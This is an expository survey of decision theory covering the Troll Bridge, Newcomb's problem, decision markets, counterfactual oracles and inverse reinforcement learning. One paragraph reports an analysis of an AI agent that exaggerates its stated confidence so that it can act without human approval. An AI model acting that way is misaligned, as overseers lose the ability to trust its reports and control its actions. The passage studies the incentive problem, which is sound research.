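These probabilities are an example of a fully mixed distribution close to certainty. If the second agent chooses 1, the first has probably stopped, so the expected payoff is only 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01. Choosing 1/2 gives an expected payoff of about 0.5, so the second agent prefers it. As the small probabilities shrink towards zero in the same pattern, the agents always get 1/2, although they could have had 1. Taking the limit gives the missing values, but these depend on which small probabilities shrink fastest, as do a player's beliefs after a surprising move.

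### The chicken rule and the Troll Bridge

A logical agent can prevent spurious proofs by immediately taking any action it proves it will not take. Decision theorists call this the chicken rule. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so an agent with consistent logic never finds one.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a method with a similar effect. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for a policy that provably leads to that outcome, returning the first one it finds. If the agent could prove that it would not choose a policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, because a false condition implies anything. It might then choose that policy and contradict the proof. This protection works only when the agent reasons about itself. Suppose another program always chooses Low, which is worth 1, when Medium is worth 2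 and High is worth 3. The method may return Medium as that program's best choice, since the program provably never chooses it.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem for agents that use the chicken rule, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or take a worse route, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a "dumb" reason. In the version with probabilities, the agent crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and otherwise does whatever has the higher expected value. The troll counts only the first reason as dumb. The agent can then reason as follows:

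1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I expected −10 from crossing and 0 from the other route, so I did not cross for its expected value. I must have crossed because I gave crossing probability zero.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does lead to −10.
4. Therefore, if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

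The agent is now certain that crossing would lead to the explosion, so it takes the other route. It does this even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion, because it never weighs the risk that its logic is inconsistent against the gain of 10.

Exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at random, because a similar proof still works. An exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. A typical reinforcement learning program, which proves nothing about itself, can keep crossing if it starts out expecting a good result.

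One reader replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. Demski answered that a chess player should work out the consequences of a move before judging it insane, or they might avoid a good move only because they never make such moves. Demski uses situations like the Troll Bridge to test whether a theory of "what would happen if" is correct, and does not claim that they are common.

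The chicken rule prevents spurious proofs in ordinary problems, so dropping it because of the Troll Bridge would bring back a more common failure. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski still argues for keeping conditional probabilities. If an agent's view of what would happen after an action differs from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Demski concludes that evidential decision theory gives the correct values, but considers the Troll Bridge a real problem for it.

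### Making false predictions infinitely good

Infra-Bayesian decision theory, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is designed for agents that cannot represent the world exactly. The agent considers a set of possible environments and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. In Newcomb's problem, each environment includes a fixed prediction of what the agent will do. The "Nirvana trick" gives the agent an infinite reward if it acts contrary to that prediction.

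| Policy | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1 million | Infinite | $1 million |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The worst case is always an environment with a correct prediction, so the agent takes one box. It does not need a probability for its own action. An impossible combination of prediction and action has an infinite value instead of an undefined one, so it never affects the worst case. Critics object that the infinite reward is artificial, and that in this problem the agent acts like an evidential agent that gives wrong predictions probability zero.

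The trick can fail when the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. Consider an agent that takes only the large box when it is full, but takes both boxes when it is empty. In one possible environment, the predictor wrongly predicts that this agent always takes both, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. It never sees a full box, so its actions never contradict the false prediction, it gets no infinite reward, and its worst case is $1,000. If the large box were full 1% of the time regardless of the prediction, the agent would sometimes contradict the prediction, and its worst case would be $1 million again. The trick therefore also requires a positive probability, in this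 case that the agent sees a full box.

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a newer formalism that does not need infinite rewards. The probabilities of the observations in an environment can add up to less than one, and the agent minimises its worst-case loss. The missing probability adds no loss, so an environment can assign zero loss to the case where a prediction is false.

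*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that learns by infra-Bayesian methods and faces Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, the predictor expects one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The transparent box contains $1. If a full opaque box contained $10, the agent's expected reward would be

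$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1 - p).$$

This increases with p whenever α is above 55%, so the best policy is always to take one box above that accuracy and always to take both below it. In the experiments, the agent consistently chose the best policy at each accuracy. It had full information about the rewards, so the test doesn't show whether it could have learned the value of a policy it never used.

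### Can you predict a choice while you are making it?

Some philosophers think a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its own options, so these problems start with a mistake. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended it under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Both appealed to betting. Suppose you prefer walking to work over cycling, and the difference is worth £2 to you. If someone offers you a bet that wins £3 if you cycle, you will accept and cycle. If it wins only £1, you will refuse and walk. The stake you would lose by walking makes no difference, because you would never accept the bet and then walk. Your willingness to bet therefore shows how much you prefer walking, but not how likely you think you are to walk.

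Levi also made an argument close to Pruss's puzzle. Agents who are certain that they will choose rationally have already ruled out every inferior option, so the advice to choose the best option no longer excludes anything. Levi concluded that deliberating agents should not assume that they will choose rationally.

In 2002 Wlodek Rabinowicz distinguished a weak version of the thesis, that a deliberating agent cannot be certain which option it will choose, from a strong version, that it cannot have any probabilities for its options. He criticised the arguments for the strong version. The weak version would rule out the certainty that causes the five-and-ten problem, but not the agent in the cosmic-ray example, which gives both options a positive probability. The strong version would also rule out that agent and ε-exploring agents that know their own ε.

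*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) gives a mathematical argument for something like the weak thesis. It divides a person into a system that forms beliefs and a system that makes decisions. If the belief system knew exactly what the decision system would do, questions about other decisions would make no sense under the laws of probability. The belief system must therefore be uncertain about the decision system's algorithm and inputs. Whether taking one box then looks best in Newcomb's problem depends strongly on how much more the agent thinks the predictor knows about its decision system than the agent itself does.

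James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that agents can have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating. Such beliefs can make themselves true, so Joyce thought that a free agent need not base them on prior evidence in the usual way. Hájek also rejected the thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). One answer to the betting argument is that offering a bet changes the agent's incentives, which makes bets a poor measure of the probability but doesn't show that the agent has none. Yang Liu and Huw Price argued in 2019 that the disagreement is partly about terminology, but that the thesis has a valid core.

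The five-and-ten problem shows a risk of self-fulfilling beliefs. An evidential agent that is certain it will take the $5 can no longer make the comparison with the $10 that could have changed its mind. Joyce favours causal decision theory, which still values the $10 correctly. An evidential agent could instead remain uncertain because it has not finished thinking. Programmers cannot yet rely on this because there is no accepted account of how an agent should reason about its own unfinished calculations.

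### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, design theoretical agents that depart from the strong thesis. Each agent has a prior over "universes" that include both its own behaviour and its surroundings, and it updates on both its actions and its observations. It can therefore treat its own cooperation as evidence that a similar agent will cooperate.

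To plan, the agent needs the probability of each observation given each action it could take. Meulemans and colleagues note that if the agent's model gives an action probability zero, the probabilities of observations given that action are undefined, and so is the best policy. They therefore require the model to give every finite history of actions and observations a positive probability, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". The model can easily meet this requirement by including one universe in which everything happens uniformly at random.

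The random universe ensures that the values exist, but they may not be sensible. Suppose the website program gives it a prior of 1%, and in every other universe it considers, the program shows item A. When the program conditions on showing B, only the random universe remains, where a visitor clicks half the time. The program therefore values B at 0.5 clicks per visit, whether B's true rate is 10% or 90%. It will try B if A's click rate is 30% but not if A's rate is 60%. A larger set of hypotheses could include universes in which the program shows B for better reasons, and B's value would then depend on the relative weights of all the universes in which the program shows B.

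If the agent's prior also gives a positive probability to the universe it actually inhabits, its predictions of its own behaviour become accurate over time. If its policy is deterministic, the probabilities it assigns to its other actions approach zero but never reach it. The value of every action therefore stays defined, but the values of actions it never takes depend on hypotheses that its experience has made very improbable. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent with a dogmatic prior may never correct its beliefs about such actions, even though it relies on those beliefs whenever it plans.

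## Can an adviser be kept honest about options that will not be chosen?

A decision maker who cannot try every option can ask experts what each one would lead to, and pay them for accuracy once the result is known. But only the chosen option produces a result. If the forecasts determine the choice, an expert can lie about an option to get it rejected, and the lie will never be found out. The decision maker can prevent this by giving every option some chance of being chosen, but will then sometimes take a bad one. The alternatives avoid this problem but need other assumptions, or give up on honest forecasts for the rejected options.

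### Paying for a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment from the forecast and the outcome. Suppose an expert reports a probability r that a project will succeed, and receives one minus the squared error. The payment is 1 − (1 − r)² if the project succeeds and 1 − r² if it fails. An expert who believes that the probability is p then expects

$$1 - p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2.$$

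Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when r = p. An expert therefore maximizes expected payment only by reporting p. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such rules to make decisions. In a decision market, experts take turns publishing forecasts for every option, and the decision maker chooses an option based on the final forecasts. Each expert's payment is the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one, so experts earn money only by improving on the forecast before theirs. Hanson suggested cancelling all payments for options the decision maker does not take.

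### A lie that nobody tests

Suppose a company can fund project A or project B, and its only expert believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. The company funds the project with the higher forecast and pays the expert one minus the squared error of the forecast for that project. If the expert is honest, the company funds A and the expert's expected payment is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the expert reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company funds B and the expected payment is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The lie cuts the company's chance of success from 60% to 10%, and the company never finds out how A would have done.

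The expert prefers B because its failure is easy to predict, but a different payment formula can remove that motive. Suppose the expert receives 2r − r² after a success and pays r² after a failure. The expected payment is then p² − (r − p)², which is 0.36 for an honest forecast of A and 0.01 for one of B. The expert now wants the company to fund A and reports 0.6 for it. But any report below 0.6 for B earns the same, so the company learns little about B.

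In a market, an expert can also gain by steering the choice towards the option whose forecast most needs correcting. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind, and the expert is paid nothing because the wind forecast has not changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects a payment of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

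### Why every option needs a chance

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule makes full honesty strictly best if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues generalised this to any decision rule, meaning a policy that turns forecasts into probabilities of choosing each option. They proved that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if its decision rule has full support after every possible set of forecasts.

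The proof resembles the example of the website that never shows item B. Suppose some set of final forecasts gives project B no chance of being funded, and two experts agree about A but disagree about B. One thinks B would succeed 10% of the time, and the other thinks 90%. While B has no chance of being funded, both experts expect the same payment from any report, so the same report is best for both, and it cannot be honest for both.

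Full support is also sufficient, because the decision maker can divide each payment by the probability of the option taken. Let φ_a be the probability of taking option a, and s(r_a, p_a) the expected score for reporting r_a when the expert believes p_a. The expected payment is

$$\sum_a \varphi_a \cdot \frac{1}{\varphi_a}\, s(r_a, p_a) = \sum_a s(r_a, p_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, as they do in inverse-propensity estimation. The expert's expected payment is the same as if the company tried every project and paid for each forecast separately, so the expert gains nothing by steering the choice. In the example, an honest expert expects to earn 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for A lowers this by 0.55², or about 0.30, regardless of which project the report makes more likely to be chosen.

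### The price of a small probability

If the company funds B 1% of the time, the payment for B has to be 100 times as large as it would be without the division. An honest expert then receives 99 if the company funds B and B fails. The table is for an honest expert and a company that funds A whenever it does not fund B.

| Chance of funding B | Multiplier for B | Payment if B fails | Standard deviation of the payment | Company's chance of success |
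|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.98 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.90 | 2.6 | 55% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 9.3 | 59.5% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 94 | 59.995% |
| 0 | none | none | 0.1 | 60% |

The expected payment is 1.67 in the first four rows. As the chance of funding B shrinks, the company wastes fewer decisions but has to be able to afford a larger payment, and the expert's incentive to be honest about B depends on an event that will probably never happen. That incentive works for an expert who cares only about the average payment, but one who dislikes risk may value a 1% chance of 99 at much less than 0.99.

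The company must also fund B when the random draw requires it, even if everyone agrees that B is worse. Chen and colleagues concede that such a promise may not be credible. But the company doesn't have to announce the probabilities in advance, because they cancel. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) note in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that forecasters only need to trust that the rule has full support.

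They also show how to run such a market by selling securities, which many traders find more familiar than scoring rules. When the company funds B with probability 1%, a security on B's success pays $100 if B is funded and succeeds, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks B would succeed 10% of the time values it at 0.01 × 0.1 × $100 = $0.10. Traders pay when they buy, so the company never has to collect money from someone whose forecast was bad.

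A single expert whose own forecast determines the probabilities allows a narrow exception. Suppose the company charges the expert r_A² + r_B² whatever happens, and pays 2r_a/φ_a if the project it funds, a, succeeds. The expert expects

$$2r_A p_A + 2r_B p_B - r_A^2 - r_B^2 = p_A^2 + p_B^2 - (r_A - p_A)^2 - (r_B - p_B)^2,$$

so honesty is strictly best. If the expert reports exactly zero for B, the terms for B vanish and the company can safely give B no chance. An expert who thought that B had some chance would lose by reporting zero, because that gives up the reward for B's success. But if the report is one in a million, the company must still fund B with positive probability. Chen and colleagues prove that all such exceptions are similarly rare: arbitrarily close to any forecast that rules an option out, there is another that does not.

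*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) derives the general form of every payment that makes honesty optimal for a given decision rule. This form includes the same division by the option's probability. When that probability is zero, the payment can be almost anything because it will never be made.

### Do learning programs discover the lie?

Even when a theorem shows that a forecaster could profit by lying, a given forecaster may not find the profitable lie. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated programs that learn from their payments. The decision maker chooses between two urns and wants a good one. Two thirds of the balls in a good urn are red, compared with one third in a bad urn. Each program sees a ball from one urn and then revises the previous forecasts for both.

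When the decision maker chose the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, the programs learned to report accurately. Their final forecasts were about as good as those of a single program that saw all the balls. The decision maker got fewer good urns than an ideal one would, because 10% of its choices went to the urn with the worse forecast.

With a deterministic rule, most programs working alone still learned to be honest, although lying would have paid more. Others learned to lower their forecast for urn 2 after drawing a red ball from urn 1. A program that has seen a ball from urn 1 can improve only the forecast for urn 1, so it earns more if the decision maker picks that urn. None learned to lower the forecast for urn 2 after a blue ball. A blue ball makes urn 1 look worse, so the program would have to lower the forecast for urn 2 much further to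 change the choice. A smaller lie reduces its earnings without changing the choice, so a program that learns by small adjustments has trouble learning the larger one.

When three programs reported in turn under the deterministic rule, the first exaggerated the chances of both urns and earned most of the reward. Its forecast for an urn counted only if the decision maker chose that urn, which was more likely if the later programs had also seen good signs. The later programs corrected the exaggeration, and the final forecasts were about as accurate as under the random rule. These results suggest that a deterministic market can work in practice, but its accuracy depended on how the programs learned and on later programs correcting the first report. A more capable forecaster might find ways to lie that these programs missed.

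### Honest forecasts without a random choice

The decision maker can choose deterministically if they can test the forecasts against something other than the chosen option's result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes asking experts to forecast a signal that the decision maker already holds, such as the result of a private product test. Suppose the test is right two thirds of the time, whether the product would succeed or fail. An expert who gives A a 60% chance of success should forecast a good test result with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 53%. For B, the forecast should be 37%. The company can convert these forecasts back into chances of success and take the better project every time.

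The signal must be related to success, and the experts' own information must be independent of the signal given the projects' true quality. If the company has tested only one project, the experts must not know which, or they would have no reason to be honest about the other. A noisy test weakens the incentive to be honest. An error of 10 percentage points about a project's success changes the forecast of the test by only 3.3 points, so under the quadratic rule the expected penalty is a ninth of what it would be with a perfect test.

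A company without a signal can get one from an adviser who receives a share of its profit, and use it to score everyone else. Alternatively, it can ask two people for their signals and pay them when their answers match, adjusting the payment based on earlier tasks so that they gain nothing by always giving the same answer. Both methods fail if the people supplying the signal collude with the forecasters. The second method has the further weakness that honesty is only a Nash equilibrium.

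York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, rely on each adviser's uncertainty about what the others will report. A lender asks several members of a community to report simultaneously how likely a neighbour is to repay a loan, then applies a fixed rule to the combined reports. Suppose the lender averages two reports and lends if the average is above 60%. An adviser who reports 40% cannot be sure that the lender will refuse, because the other adviser may report more than 80%. The adviser's forecast may therefore be tested against whether the neighbour repays, even though the lender never randomises.

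The adviser's beliefs, rather than the lender's policy, must now give approval a positive probability, and they may not. An adviser who reports 10% knows that the average of the two reports cannot exceed 55%, so the lender will refuse the loan no matter what the other adviser reports. Reports of 5%, 10% and 15% then all earn the same. York and colleagues call their condition for ensuring strict incentives a "grain of no veto".

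The payment formula must also remove any gain from getting a loan approved. If the lender pays only when it lends, an adviser who thinks a borrower has a 50% chance of repaying may report just over the lender's 60% threshold in order to be paid. York and colleagues avoid this with a scoring rule whose expected payment is lowest at the lender's threshold. This rule makes honesty optimal when the lender has enough money for every good loan, but not when borrowers compete for a limited number of loans. For that case, York and colleagues use payments modelled on auctions.

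### Asking for a recommendation instead

A company that only wants to choose well can ask one expert which project to fund and offer a share of the profit. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance, a success is worth £1 million, and the expert gets 1%. Recommending A then earns the expert £6,000 on average, while recommending B earns £1,000. The company can follow the advice every time. It can also learn how likely A is to succeed by asking the expert for a probability r, then paying 2r − r² after a success and charging r² after a failure. But it gets no reliable forecast for B, so it cannot check the comparison or know how likely B is to succeed if A becomes unavailable.

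Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule of this kind exists only for certain preferences, including those of anyone who maximises expected value. They leave open how to combine recommendations from several experts. The expert must also have no other interest in the decision. An expert whose brother runs project B might give up £5,000 to have the company fund it.

Dividing the score by a probability can also fail to keep an adviser honest when the adviser has an outside interest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyses an AI agent that may act without human approval only if it reports enough confidence. Suppose the threshold is 90%, the agent's true chance of success is 80%, and training penalises the squared error of its report. Reporting 90% instead of 80% raises its average penalty by 0.01. If training also adds a reward of more than 0.01 for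 acting without approval, the agent does better by exaggerating, even though the overseer scores every report, including those that lead to a refusal. Dividing by a probability doesn't help because it rescales only the score, and the agent's gain comes from the action itself.

### An answer that nobody reads

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing, but would certainly fail if depositors read a forecast above 50%. Under the quadratic rule, a published forecast of 5% earns 0.9525 on average, while a forecast of 100% causes the failure and earns 1. To avoid such problems in paid advice from language models, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) gives the general principle that a report may influence the decision but should not influence the standard used to score it.

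Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle applies this idea to an AI system that answers questions. After the system writes its answer, a random event decides whether anyone will read it. If people read the answer, the system gets no reward. If the answer stays hidden, the operators wait for the outcome and score the answer against it. The bank has a 5% chance of failing when the forecast stays hidden, so the system does best by answering 5%.

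The answer must sometimes go unread, because otherwise every answer would earn zero and the system would have no incentive to be accurate. A 1% chance is enough in principle, but the operators then lose one answer in a hundred, perhaps when they need it most. The system must also be unable to affect the random event that decides whether the answer is read, and must give a nonzero probability to its going unread. Even then, the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. A forecast of flood deaths may be correct for the case where people stay but far too high once they have read it and left.

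If the company always funds A when the answer is hidden, the system's forecast about B is never tested, so the system can still say anything about B. The company could instead flip a coin between A and B when the answer is hidden, and fund the project with the better forecast when it is visible. Only the hidden cases count for the system's reward, and its report can't affect which project is funded in them, so honesty about both projects is best without dividing by any probability. If answers are hidden 1% of the time, the company funds B in 0.5% of cases, and its chance of success falls by a quarter of a percentage point.

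## What do always-optimal choices reveal about the chooser's goals?

People may be unable or unwilling to say accurately what they want, so researchers often try to infer their goals from behaviour. If someone always chooses the option that best serves their goals, an observer learns which option is best for them but not how much better it is than the others. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more, as long as they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones and the observer knows how much less often.

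### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its actions. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach machines tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. The goal is represented as a reward function, which gives a number for each step the agent takes. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a and then acts optimally. In this total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is lower for more impatient agents. Researchers usually assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions.

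Suppose a cat can be in the kitchen or on the sofa, and each minute it either stays where it is or moves to the other place. The observer sees that it always goes to the sofa and stays there. Let $r_K$ and $r_S$ be the rewards for a minute in each place, and V the total discounted reward from a given starting place:

$$V(\text{sofa}) = r_S + \gamma V(\text{sofa}), \qquad V(\text{kitchen}) = r_K + \gamma V(\text{sofa}).$$

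The cat's behaviour is optimal if $V(\text{sofa}) \ge V(\text{kitchen})$, which is true whenever $r_S \ge r_K$. The observer learns only that $r_S \ge r_K$.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, the observed action a* must lead to next states that are worth at least as much, on average, as those of any alternative a:

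$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s').$$

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all these inequalities, because every V is then zero. If the cat cares about nothing, staying on the sofa is as good as any other choice. Rewards of 1 for the sofa and 0 for the kitchen also fit, as do 1,000 and 0, or −5 and −6. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the sofa 1 and the kitchen −1, but rewards of 0.1 and 0 fit the cat's behaviour just as well.

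### How mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

A Boltzmann-rational agent uses softmax selection, so the probability of each action grows exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}.$$

The rationality parameter β is the inverse of the temperature, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. When we divide the probability of action A by that of action B, the sums cancel:

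$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\beta[Q(A)-Q(B)]}, \qquad \ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,[Q(A)-Q(B)].$$

An observer who knows β can therefore calculate the difference in value from how often the agent chooses each action.

| Share of choices that are A | Q(A) − Q(B) if β = 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 |
| 100% | no finite value |

If someone chooses A 1,000 times out of 1,000, the observer can be 95% confident that the probability of A is at least 99.7%. If β = 1, the difference is then at least 5.8, with no upper limit. The observer needs to know β because a difference of 2 with β = 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a difference of 1 with β = 2.

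With more than two options, an observer can also learn from mistakes how the inferior ones compare. If three meals are worth 2, 1 and 0 to a Boltzmann-rational diner with β = 1, the diner orders them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The observer can then predict what the diner will order when the favourite is sold out. An optimal diner always orders the favourite, so the observer can't tell which meal comes second.

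An observer can infer how much an agent prefers one option to another only if the frequency of the agent's mistakes depends on how bad they are. Giving every option a positive probability doesn't guarantee this. An ε-greedy agent with two options and ε = 24% picks the better one 88% of the time, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 100. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 will infer a difference of about 2 in both cases.

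### What unlimited observation leaves open

Even complete knowledge of a policy does not uniquely determine the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to the reward function leave each kind of policy the same.

One such change is potential shaping. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. Over a long sequence of steps, almost everything cancels:

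$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so it doesn't affect any choice. For the cat, let γ be 0.9 and Φ be 10 for the sofa and 0 for the kitchen. The cat gains 9 for moving to the sofa, loses 1 for each minute it stays there, and loses 10 for leaving. Moving to the sofa and staying forever adds 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0 to its total.

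Another change redistributes reward among an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. If a walk is equally likely to end in sun or rain, a reward of 10 for sun and 0 for rain has the same average as a reward of 5 in both cases.

Optimality-preserving changes are a much broader class, since they include every change that keeps the same actions optimal in each state, however much the value of the other actions rises or falls.

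| Observed policy | What the policy determines |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, with known β | The reward function, up to potential shaping and redistribution |
| Optimal, taking every best action with positive probability | Which actions are best in each state, and so the reward function up to optimality-preserving changes |
| Optimal, but never taking some of the actions that tie for best | At least one best action in each state, but not all of them |

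Skalse and colleagues call the policy in the middle row maximally supportive. The agent in the last row has a fixed tie-breaking rule. If it always picks A when A and B tie, the observer cannot tell a tie from a preference for A. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, among optimal policies, only the maximally supportive one reveals which policies are optimal.

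They also prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the ranking of all policies from best to worst. An optimal policy generally does not, unless there is only one state with two actions. The full ranking is useful when a machine has learned the reward function but cannot find or carry out the best policy and must use another.

An optimal agent may also never visit some states. If the cat starts on the sofa and never leaves, the observer doesn't learn what it would do in the kitchen. A Boltzmann-rational cat would eventually try every action in every state it could reach.

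The ambiguity that remains under Boltzmann rationality matters only if the environment changes. Suppose staying at home is worth 3. When sun and rain are equally likely, a walk is worth 5 under both reward functions in the weather example. If the chance of sun falls to 10%, the walk is worth 1 under one function and still 5 under the other, so staying home is optimal under the first and walking is optimal under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any immediate reward for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

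### When one mistake rules out the truth

Assuming that the agent is perfectly optimal can also rule out too much. Under this assumption, a choice that is suboptimal for a given reward function has probability zero if that function is the agent's true one. A Bayesian observer who sees one such choice therefore rules out that reward function permanently, just as a single tail rules out the two-headed coin.

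Suppose someone who prefers A chooses it 999 times and then presses the button for B by accident. If an observer assumes that every choice is optimal, the accident rules out that A is better, and the other 999 choices rule out that B is better. The observer has to conclude that A and B are equally good or, if that hypothesis had a prior of zero, gets an undefined posterior (0/0). An observer who instead assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 estimates that A's reward is higher by ln 999, or about 6.9. In larger problems, a few slips can rule out every reward function except those under which the agent is indifferent. A reward of zero everywhere is never ruled out, because every choice is optimal under it.

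Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define when a model of behaviour tolerates an error. The observer must still learn a reward function equivalent to the true one when the agent behaves differently from the model. The definition excludes data that is impossible under the model, because the result then depends on the learning algorithm.

By this standard, Skalse and Abate show that the assumption of perfect optimality is not robust to any error. An observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality will still identify the best actions if the agent takes every action with positive probability and the best ones most often. But to rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about the parameter β.

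### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that a Boltzmann-rational agent can reveal its reward function completely in a situation where a rational agent reveals nothing. The agent chooses between two actions, one worth θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other worth 0. A rational agent takes the first action whatever θ is. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every θ.

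The proof assumes that the observer knows this probability exactly. With β = 1, the agent takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices if θ is 10, and once in 60,000 if θ is 11. An observer would need a very long record of choices to tell these two values of θ apart.

Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each of which could have one of four sizes, so there were 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and used Bayes' theorem to infer the rewards, knowing exactly how the simulated person made decisions. With 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses, based on prospect theory. Excessive optimism was the most informative. These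 comparisons used the best setting for each kind of irrationality, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

A bias can make an agent's goals easier to infer from its behaviour. In one grid world, a rational agent always takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a second, nearer reward is worth 1 or 0. A short-sighted agent that plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. An observer can therefore tell the two cases apart by watching the short-sighted agent, but not by watching the rational one.

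The same effect appeared with a simulated driver merging between two slower cars. The driver cared about keeping up speed to one of four possible degrees, and the observer started with equal probability on each. The table converts the observer's average error score into the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the true degree. The last column gives the similarity between the true reward function and one estimated by a different method, where 1 is a perfect match.

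| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability of the true degree | Similarity of the estimated reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars no matter how much they cared about speed, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Because these mistakes depended on the drivers' goals, the observer could learn from them without any randomness in the drivers' choices.

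### The cost of the wrong model

These gains require the observer to know which bias the person has. When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, its inferences were sometimes worse than the prior it held before seeing any behaviour. In the grid world, an observer who doesn't know that the agent is short-sighted will infer from its choice of the nearer reward that this reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. In many cases, though, the observer needed to know only the kind of bias, not its exact strength. All the people in these experiments were simulated, and real people have several biases at once.

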